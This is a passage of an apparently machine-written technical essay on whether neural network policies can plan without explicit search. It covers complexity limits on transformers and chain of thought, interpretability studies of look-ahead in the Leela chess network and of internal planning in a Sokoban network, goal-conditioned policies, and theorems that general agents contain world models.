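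Deciding whether a route exists between two corners in a town with one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰. A policy that answers prescriptive questions may have to solve this problem. Suppose the ring road always leads to the hospital, but any route through the old town would be quicker. The quickest first turn is into the old town exactly when its one-way streets allow a route through. A policy that always gave the quickest turn, in towns of every size, would therefore also solve the route problem.

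Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues tested something close to this in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023). They trained networks to move trucks between cities along one-way roads, using maps with fewer than 10 cities, and then tried them on larger maps. One network always had three layers, while the other had more layers on larger maps, reaching 11 for 50 cities.

| Success rate | 10 cities | 30 cities | 50 cities |
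|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Layers increase with the map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three-layer network didn't have enough steps to follow the longer routes. The other network's layers could reuse the same weights, so it gained depth without learning anything new.

Depth mattered less when any working plan was acceptable. Mao and colleagues also trained networks to uncover a particular block in a pile. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network always succeeded, because putting blocks on the table at random eventually works, but it took 15.7 moves on average, while a deeper network took 3.5. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, Mao and colleagues think even a general policy that finds inefficient solutions is probably too complex for a network of fixed size.

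### How much a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token goes back into the network as input, so the number of steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length n of the question:

- If the chain grows only with the logarithm of n, it adds little, and they know of no concrete problem that it makes solvable.
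- A chain proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one by one and updates a memory of fixed size.
- With about n² steps, a model can solve the problem of routes through one-way streets.
- Chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P.

A transformer therefore cannot solve the host's problem even with a polynomial-length chain of thought, unless P equals NP. The positive results also assume slightly nonstandard attention and normalization, and they prove only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports in its survey of related work that Li and colleagues proved that a chain of thought also lets transformers with fixed numerical precision solve problems with many sequential steps.

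These theorems leave open how often a model without a chain of thought would be wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. One of its tasks is like tracking five cups on a table. Each move rearranges the cups in one of 60 ways, and the model has to name the arrangement after n random moves. As n grows, the ceiling falls to one in 60, which is no better than guessing. A model that writes down the arrangement after every move can always get it right.

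Their experiments with small transformers closely matched this. Models that wrote a full chain solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 moves, but could only guess when the researchers erased the chain before the answer. Models trained without a chain solved short sequences but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer sequences before failing.

Replacing the chain with filler tokens can't raise accuracy above the ceiling either, because filler gives the network more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. GPT-6 Astra did benefit from filler, but its scores may have been below the ceiling.

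He and colleagues also erased the reasoning chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on these problems without a chain. Astra solves most competition problems when it answers at once, so much of the drop probably comes from how those models learned to work.

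### What "reliably" would have to mean

The old argument is about systems that reliably give good advice, and each theorem uses a particular standard of reliability. The table lists each standard that becomes unattainable as the problem grows, and any unproved assumption the theorem relies on. Except in the last row, the limits apply to networks or circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially.

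| Task | What becomes unattainable | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the bit-flipping puzzle | The exact value, using only AND, OR and NOT | None |
| Shifting binary digits | 92% of the best reward | None |
| Tracking cups | Doing noticeably better than guessing | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Quickest turn with one-way streets | The right answer on every map | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Predicting a circuit's output | The right answer for every circuit | TC⁰ ≠ P |
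| Planning the party | The right first move for every list of conditions | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Persuading the checker | More than a small fraction of the best expected reward | PSPACE has problems without polynomial-size circuits |

The classes NC¹ and NL lie between TC⁰ and P, so a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would settle all four assumptions that mention TC⁰. Most complexity theorists expect all of these assumptions to be true. The two results that need no assumption constrain real networks the least, because real networks can count and can often receive their input in a more convenient form.

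For tasks that demand the right answer every time, the theorem holds even if a circuit fails on only one input of each large size. He and colleagues distinguish these tasks from those where every shallow circuit fails on some fixed share of cases, and from those, like tracking cups, where a shallow circuit can only guess. A network could be right on all but a vanishing share of maps without contradicting the theorem about one-way streets, and someone asking for directions would call it reliable. Worst cases matter more when an opponent is looking for them, as the program that learned to beat KataGo did.

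The theorems also concern problems that grow without limit, whereas a particular town has a fixed size. Suppose a network knows which of the town's 200 corners are one street apart. By joining pairs of trips, it can work out which corners are up to two streets apart, then four, then eight. Eight rounds cover every route in the town. Each round takes only a few layers, and the network has to keep track of 40,000 pairs of corners. It could also keep the shortest time for each pair. A network with several dozen layers could therefore, in principle, always give the turn on the quickest route in a town of this size. Chess has a fixed board too, so the theorems don't establish that a network without search must play it badly.

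Even where a theorem applies, it often shows only that an answer takes many steps in sequence. Those steps need not be planning, as the cup task illustrates.

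## Whether search happens inside the network

A chess network plays "without search" when no program around it tries out moves, but the network itself may have learned to do something similar. Leela's policy network passes a position through 15 layers before it outputs move probabilities, and training favors any use of those layers that leads to better moves. One possible use is working out what would follow a sacrifice.

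A policy network that searches internally would look like any other from the outside, so researchers have to examine its computation. If the network searches at runtime, they should find candidate actions, predicted consequences, scores and a choice there.

Looking ahead is only part of search. A visitor who traces the bridge route on a map and notices the steps has looked ahead along one route. To search, the visitor also has to trace the market route and compare the two. A network could likewise look ahead without comparing alternatives.

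### Methods for examining a network

Each layer of a network passes a large set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers study them in four main ways:

- In probing, they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict something from the activations, such as a move that the player will make later.
- In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy. They then rerun it on the original with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the copy. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information stored there.
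- In ablation, they set part of the network to zero and see what it can no longer do.
- To read out a policy at each layer, they switch off the later layers and send the activations straight to the output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there.

A probe can mislead because it may compute the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes recovered the whole board from its activations, but they were complex enough that they might have computed it themselves. A later study by Nanda and colleagues resolved this doubt. Researchers can also check for the problem by training the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does well there too, its success is little evidence of what the trained network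 has learned.

### Future moves in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied the first three methods to a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters. To find positions that are hard to play by rule of thumb, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

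In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch the activations for one square at a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) sharply reduced the probability of the correct first move, with an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The researchers excluded the first move's own square and the square they had altered, since both should obviously matter, and found the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only 37%.

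They also found that information often travels from the follow-up's square to the first move's square through one of Leela's 360 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight for this pair to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

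Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for the other two pieces. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this was at least as damaging as a drop from 50% to 18%, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that the network predicts consequences, because it concerns what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

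Finally, a probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe managed only 15%.

These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network solves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. That was true of 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

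The opponent's reply is also missing from most of the causal evidence. Patching the reply's square had no comparable effect when that square differed from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. But a player who looks ahead has to predict the reply before choosing the follow-up, so the case for step-by-step look-ahead has a gap.

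Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines and found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, the seventh counting both sides. The traces weakened with distance, and at the seventh move, probes were only somewhat more accurate than on a random network. Probes also detected the opponent's replies, though patching still gave no clear sign that the network uses them directly.

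The head that connects the follow-up to the first move also seems to carry information back from later moves. It responds to a pattern, such as a capture on one square followed by a move to another, wherever the pattern occurs in the line. This is evidence against the network having memorized a separate rule for every combination. But the head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and a different head is more active when it doesn't, so the network does not appear to use one general procedure for all positions. Cruz concludes that his evidence is not enough to tell whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

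### Comparing rival moves

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along a single line, but not whether it compares several lines. Cruz tested this using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, A and B, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of B's follow-up often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. The network's choice between two moves therefore depends partly on what each would lead to.

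This result doesn't require the network to compare the two lines. Move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B raises the probability of A. The result would be the same if the network evaluated each move separately and the output stage only converted the scores into probabilities. Cruz also found that when both lines fit the head's pattern, the head carried information back along each line without mixing them, which supports the same interpretation.

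Lin and colleagues examined a newer Leela network, BT4, in finer detail. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time, and labeled some of them by hand. One, for example, is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. For each position, they took the network's two most probable moves and found the 100 features with the most influence on each.

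Overlap is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. It averaged 7%, so about 13 of each move's 100 features also influenced the rival move.

| Positions | Overlap | Approximate number of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | 3 |
| Two moves about equally preferred | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
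| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Removing a feature also influenced later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move. In positions with a clear favorite, the average effects were 67.1% and 1.8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues read this as parallel reasoning, in which the network evaluates several moves side by side.

They also note that the network's design encourages this separation. The output stage computes each move's score only from the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Two moves in different parts of the board therefore tend to use different features, even if the network evaluates both by simple pattern recognition. The low overlap is evidence that the evaluations are largely separate, but not that either involves looking ahead.

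The features do show some tactical content. In the position where BT4 underrates a mate in one, the queen can safely capture a pawn because the enemy rook doesn't defend it. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook-defense feature onto the pawn's square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as it should if the opponent could now capture the queen. The network therefore takes into account at least one possible reply by the opponent, though a player could learn to check for defended pieces without looking any further ahead.

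The studies suggest that Leela evaluates many moves in parallel, that some of these evaluations depend on later moves, and that it selects the highest-scoring move at the output. The ChessBench program compares moves in a similar way, but outside the network. MCTS also uses its results so far to choose which line to examine next, and nobody has found that kind of control inside Leela.

### Correct moves that later layers override

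Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the move the network chooses. Sandmann and colleagues read out a policy at every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, then ran a tournament between the resulting players.

| Where the policy was read out | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| After layer 5 | 993 |
| After layer 10 | 1082 |
| After layer 11 | 1117 |
| After layer 12 | 1356 |
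| After layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, barely changes in the middle and rises steeply at the end. The late rise begins in layer 12, which also contains the attention head that links the follow-up to the first move. This fits the look-ahead account, though layer 12 has 23 other heads and the network improves even more in later layers.

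The network's ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to its final ranking until the last few layers. A program that kept refining its scores for a list of candidates would probably change its ranking more gradually. But the output stage was trained on the last layer, so the middle layers may contain useful information that it can't decode.

In many chess puzzles, the correct move ranks first at a middle layer of the network but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters that had produced 23,601 solved puzzles. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

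To test whether look-ahead fails in the forgotten puzzles, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar results. The follow-up's square was again unusually important, and probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single connection between the follow-up and the first move removed the correct move from first place 29.9% of the time. So look-ahead was helping to produce the right answer before the last layer overrode it.

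To test whether a preference for safe play caused the network to forget puzzles, the researchers used measures such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. For each measure, they found the change in activations that would make the network's moves score higher, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The best version, applied just before the final layer, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

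That figure is probably weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because most of the solutions are aggressive and almost any push toward aggressive play should help. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct answer to override. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Still, the much higher rate for forgotten puzzles is what we would expect if their solutions were already partly prepared.

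The network fails about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles, and the change fixes 519 of them. The two recovery rates imply that roughly 450 of the failures are forgotten solutions. The others include mistakes in which the correct move never ranked first at any layer.

A route planner's scores determine its choice, but in Leela look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and learned habits can outweigh it. The habits are useful on the whole, since the last layer adds about 600 Elo points. But a system that gives advice, if built this way, could compute the right plan and still recommend a different one.

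A simple check outside the network would catch most of these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network again on the positions after the correct move and after the move it had originally output. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, its value output rated the position after the correct move as better.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most complete evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

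*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network, which reuses its layers and keeps a memory from one move to the next. The network runs three layers three times before every move, so each decision gets nine layers of processing in sequence. It learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no search procedure or separate model of the game.

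Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid.

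The arrows also changed as the network ran. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates plans, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and they describe it as qualitative.

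The evidence that the plans influence behavior is stronger. The experiment used 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short path. After the activations in the last layer were changed so that the internal plan followed the long path, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

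Extra computation also helps the network. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the arrows matched the agent's later actions more closely. The closer match could just mean that the network had settled on a plan, good or bad. But during training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared along with the internal plans.

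Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Individual parts of the network's memory hold the plan directly, so they didn't need probes to read it. One part, for example, is active on every square from which a box will later move right. Erasing what these parts had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the memory of the remaining parts was erased.

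The network builds a route in roughly four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Learned connections extend each mark to the square where a push in that direction would take the box. Connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn.
3. A wall or another obstacle produces a negative signal, which travels back along the route and erases its last few steps. This leaves room for a different route.
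4. When two routes start in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Extending a mark to the next square amounts to predicting the result of a push, so the network has learned part of a world model. To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route quickly suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

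Scoring is harder to identify. The strength of a route's activation doesn't reflect its length, and the network usually chooses a shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. Some standard search algorithms rely on the same principle. If a program extends every route one street at a time, the first to reach the hospital has the fewest streets, and the program never has to calculate a score. But the researchers could easily exploit the network's reliance on the first connection to make it take the longer of two routes.

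The mechanism can also work on boards larger than the 10-by-10 boards used in training. When the researchers made the connections that extend routes 40% stronger, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. Memorized positions would not help on a board that size. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a learned optimizer, meaning that it pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

### How closely the networks match the definition

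| Part of runtime search | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Many moves in parallel | Several partial routes at once |
| Predicted consequences | Some later moves, with little sign that the opponent's replies are used | The squares a box would pass through, and whether something blocks it |
| Scoring | A move's score can depend on its follow-up, but nobody has found where the network evaluates the end of a line | Activation strength and the order in which routes connect |
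| Choice | The highest final score, sometimes against the result of look-ahead | The stronger route suppresses the weaker |

The Sokoban network arguably has all four parts. It extends and erases routes on an internal copy of the board before any box moves, then acts on the result. This distinguishes it from water poured into a maze, which reaches the exit without planning, by flowing through the actual maze. The network's method is simple and works only for one kind of puzzle, but it is still planning as this argument uses the word.

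The network's design made such a method easier to learn. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, its connections link neighboring squares, and it runs the same layers repeatedly. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a recurrent network that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

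The evidence that Leela looks ahead in some tactical positions is stronger than the evidence that it searches. The network may instead have learned thousands of combinations, each with a typical first move and follow-up, so that recognizing a combination activates the squares for both moves. This would explain much of the probing and patching evidence. It fits less well with the attention heads that carry information about what a piece could do from its future square, or with the head that responds to the same pattern at different points in a line. A good test would be to change how a piece moves and check whether the look-ahead adapts without retraining. Cruz suggests research on chess with slightly different rules.

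Tree search still adds hundreds of Elo points to Leela's network, so any search the network does internally can't replace it. If the network's 15 layers already compared lines of play thoroughly, tree search would add much less.

This still makes game networks less straightforward as counterexamples to premise 3 of the old argument, which holds that selecting good actions requires predicting their consequences and scoring them. A network may still plan internally when the tree search is switched off. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that Google's small model Gemma-2-2B chose its rhyme in advance when completing a couplet, although earlier work had shown Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku doing so on the same task.

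## Policies that accept any goal

The Sokoban network plans how to get boxes onto targets and can't be given any other goal. AlphaZero's policy has the same restriction, because its input describes the position and training has fixed the goal of winning in its weights. The old argument is about an adviser that can serve any goal the questioner names, so a network with a single goal is at best a counterexample to part of it. A network that accepted many goals and still answered without search would be a better counterexample.

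### Asking a chess program how to lose

Suppose a parent playing White against a child wants to lose as quickly as possible. The parent can advance the f-pawn and the g-pawn, which lets Black's queen give mate on the second move. There are 197,281 ways for both sides to play their first two moves, and 8 of them end in checkmate, all against White.

AlphaZero's policy can't help a player who wants to lose, because its probabilities reflect how promising each move is for winning. The least probable move isn't necessarily the worst, since training pushes the probabilities of all bad moves toward zero and does little to rank them. A move that gives away a rook may have about the same probability as one that allows mate.

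A search can find the answer once someone changes its scoring rule. The new rule rewards White for being mated and subtracts a little for each move the game lasts, while Black still tries to win. This changes only g in the formula from the old argument. The rules of chess stay the same, so a program that tries every sequence finds the 8 short losses.

But AlphaZero's search doesn't try every sequence of moves. Where it stops, it relies on the network's value estimate v, which predicts the result when both players try to win. Reversing the sign of v doesn't make it a good estimate for a player trying to lose. Suppose that in one position White has lost the queen but has a safe king, and v is −0.95. In another, material is level and White could walk into mate on the next move, but v is only −0.1 because a player trying to win would avoid the mate. With the signs reversed, the program ranks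 the first position higher, although White can lose much faster in the second.

The move probabilities also keep the search from finding a quick loss. Suppose White has moved the f-pawn, Black has replied, and the policy gives the fatal g-pawn move a probability of 0.0001. The ordinary moves have reversed values of about 0.1, because White is slightly worse. After 800 simulations, the bonus for the untried g-pawn move is 0.0001 × √800, or about 0.003 if c is 1. An untried move counts as a draw, which is worth 0, so its total is also about 0.003, and the search never tries it. To lose efficiently, the program would need a network trained for losing or a search without the network, which is feasible for two moves but not for forty.

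### Networks with an input for the goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes both the situation and the goal as inputs. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) showed one way to build such a policy, by replacing the usual value V(s) with a value V(s, g) that also depends on the goal.

In a town with 200 corners, these values form a table of 40,000 entries, with a row for each starting corner and a column for each destination. Schaul and colleagues first learn some of the entries by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then look for a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives roughly the entry where that row and column meet. Finally, they train one network to produce the row's list from the situation and another to produce the column's list from the goal. If the library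 is next to the school, their columns are nearly the same, so the networks can estimate values for the library after learning only about the school. In grid mazes and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the networks' estimates generalized to goals that the researchers had left out of training.

To get a policy, the program needs values for actions as well. It can then compare the available actions once and take the best, much as the ChessBench program does with chess moves.

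The goals in these experiments were particular places to reach. A visitor who wants to get to the hospital while staying in the shade as much as possible has a goal that doesn't correspond to any one corner. To serve this visitor, the network would have to take as input a positive or negative reward for every corner.

### One representation for all rewards

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward representations for this purpose. Their method predicts which situations the agent will visit. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to situation s′ after the agent takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. If r(s′) is the reward for being in s′, the value of the action is

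Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all situations s′. Anyone who knows M can therefore evaluate an action for any reward by multiplying and adding.

The difficulty is that M depends on what the agent does later, and the best later actions depend on the reward. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, one for each possible vector z, a list of numbers that serves as a code for the goal. A forward network F and a backward network B have to satisfy two conditions:

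- M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′), where M_z counts visits under the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from situation s′.
- The policy for z takes the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. During training, the program draws many vectors z at random and adjusts F and B until they predict where each policy goes. This requires no rewards. When someone later supplies a reward r, the program computes

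z = E[r(s) B(s)]

which is the average of r(s)B(s) over situations in the training data, and then follows the policy for that z.

If we substitute the first condition into the formula for Q, the value of an action under this policy is F(s, a, z) · z, which is the quantity the policy maximizes. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value, given that it will also choose all the later actions. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, such a policy is optimal. If F and B were exact, the program would act optimally for every reward.

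For example, suppose a walker leaves the station by the left or right exit and has no further choices, so F doesn't depend on z. The expected visits to the hospital, the school and the park are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 after turning left, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 after turning right. If z has one suitably scaled number for each place, it is the list of rewards. The program scores each exit by multiplying the expected visits by these rewards and adding the results, without tracing a route. A walker who only wants the hospital has z = (1, 0, 0), so left scores 0.8 and right scores 0.2. A walker who wants the school and would also enjoy the park has z = (0, 1, 0.5), so left scores 0.25 and right scores 0.95.

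In practice, z is much shorter than the list of situations. A reward for each of 200 corners takes 200 numbers, so if z has only 50, many different rewards produce the same z and the same behavior. The method also attaches rewards to situations, not to their order. It can't express "the pharmacy first, then the hospital" unless the situation records whether the visitor has been to the pharmacy. If the bridge closes, F still predicts visits as if it were open.

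In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) tested the method on simulated walking bodies and a maze, using recorded movements that included no rewards. Given a good set of recordings, the method reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on each task separately. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) let some of the numbers in z depend on others, so that z was no longer a simple average. This helped moderately, mostly on tasks that required precise positions.

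In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues used the method to control a simulated human body. A single policy could copy a movement, take up a pose or pursue a new reward, and it was competitive with methods designed for each kind of task. Its training favored movements similar to recordings of real people, which probably makes learning easier but makes the policy less useful for goals that call for very different movements. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extended the approach to a physical humanoid robot.

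These results show that a policy can handle goals that were not in its training, without runtime search. But the tasks mostly involve moving a body, where a small change in the situation usually leads to a similar future. In chess, however, moving one pawn can turn a won position into a lost one, and such differences would be hard to represent in a short vector z.

### The prompt as a goal

A language model's prompt can express many more goals than a list of rewards can. For example, a user can type "the pharmacy first, then the hospital, and no steps" about as easily as "the hospital". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes a general policy as π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions and g is the task. A language model fits this form if we treat the request as g and the rest of the conversation as h.

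Zhu also explains how learning to predict text could train such a policy without anyone designing it. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "She needed the hospital in a hurry, so she took the bridge and arrived in nine minutes." To predict "the bridge", a model has to infer an action from a goal, as a policy does, and to predict "nine minutes" it has to infer the result of that action, as a world model does. The training text contains an enormous number of such sentences, about very many goals.

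It remains uncertain how wide the resulting range of goals is. One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a post by Beren Millidge, suggested that such models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers roughly the goals people might have. The commenter guessed that some of this flexibility survives later reinforcement learning. Losing quickly at chess should be within the range, because beginners' books include the two-move mate as a warning. Someone could just as easily ask how to draw a game while visiting as many dark squares as possible with one rook, but very little text would help a model do that.

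A policy that accepts any goal may also handle rare goals poorly, because training in Zhu's formulation maximizes the average reward over all environments and tasks. If a goal makes up one in a million of the training tasks, and each task is worth at most one point, total failure on that goal lowers the average reward by at most a millionth of a point. Training therefore does little to correct the failure. A model can accept the goal and write a fluent reply, yet give much the same advice as it would for a more common goal.

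Similarly, models that answered directly accepted the disguised block-stacking problems but solved almost none of them. A prompt can therefore express goals that the model cannot work out how to achieve.

### What a policy for many goals must contain

A policy that serves a wide range of goals must also have learned a good deal about how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many situations and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. The probability P that an action in one situation leads to another situation is assumed not to change over time. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole situation and that its policy always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

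A goal in this framework is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the pharmacy and then the hospital, or several sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

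The theorem says that an outsider can then estimate every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the bridge has a gate with a button, and the gate opens with an unknown probability P each time someone presses it. A researcher gives the agent this goal: "Either clap now and have the gate open at most k times in the next 50 presses, or whistle now and have it open more than k times." The agent can't influence how often the gate opens, so it can only choose which outcome to bet on.

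The agent should whistle when k is low and clap when k is high. The researcher raises k one step at a time and notes the value at which the agent switches to clapping. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is about 50P. If the agent first claps when k is 25, the researcher estimates P as 25/50, or one half.

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because the clap or whistle is one subgoal and each attempt adds two. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the theorem guarantees an error of at most √(0.5/80), or about 0.079.

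The actual error here is zero. When k is 24, the better bet succeeds 55.6% of the time and the worse one 44.4%. The worse bet gives the agent only 79.8% of the best possible chance, just short of the required 80%, so the agent has to whistle. By symmetry, it has to clap when k is 25, and the researcher gets exactly one half. The formula gives a looser result because it must cover every case.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the gate opens only once in a hundred attempts, the error bound for the same n and δ is 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard without learning that a bridge fails 1% of the time, which might matter a lot to someone asking for advice. But even a poor agent needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ at 0.99, the agent only has to achieve a hundredth of the best possible chance of success, but at a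 depth of 8,001 the bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.079.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. For a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the assumptions of the theorem, but the procedure still worked well on average. Because each agent planned with an explicit world model, the experiment tested the extraction procedure, not whether a network trained without such a model would learn one.

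### Shorter goals, randomness and hidden information

The theorem has an exception for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in one step. Suppose a walker wants to be at the market after the next move. Turning left is the best choice whether the chances of getting there are 90% for left and 80% for right, or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for such goals place no limits on the individual probabilities. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices give no information about those effects.

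*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the original assumptions. The first extension covers policies that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between clapping and whistling always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 its choices need not reveal anything. For the gate with 50 attempts and δ = 0.2, allowing random choices raises the guaranteed error from 0.079 to about 0.132.

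Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A researcher could ask the agent either to clap and then have the gate open three times in a row, or to whistle and then have it stay shut once. A perfect agent claps only if P³ is at least 1 − P, so P must be at least 0.68. If the agent claps, but whistles when the researcher changes "three times" to "four times", P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

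The other extension covers agents that can't see the whole situation. A walker in fog so thick that all corners look the same can still satisfy the either-or goal about the gate, because someone who wanders at random will eventually press the button 50 times. Only the first decision matters, and it requires knowing P. So the theorem still holds, even though the walker never knows where she is or whether she has succeeded.

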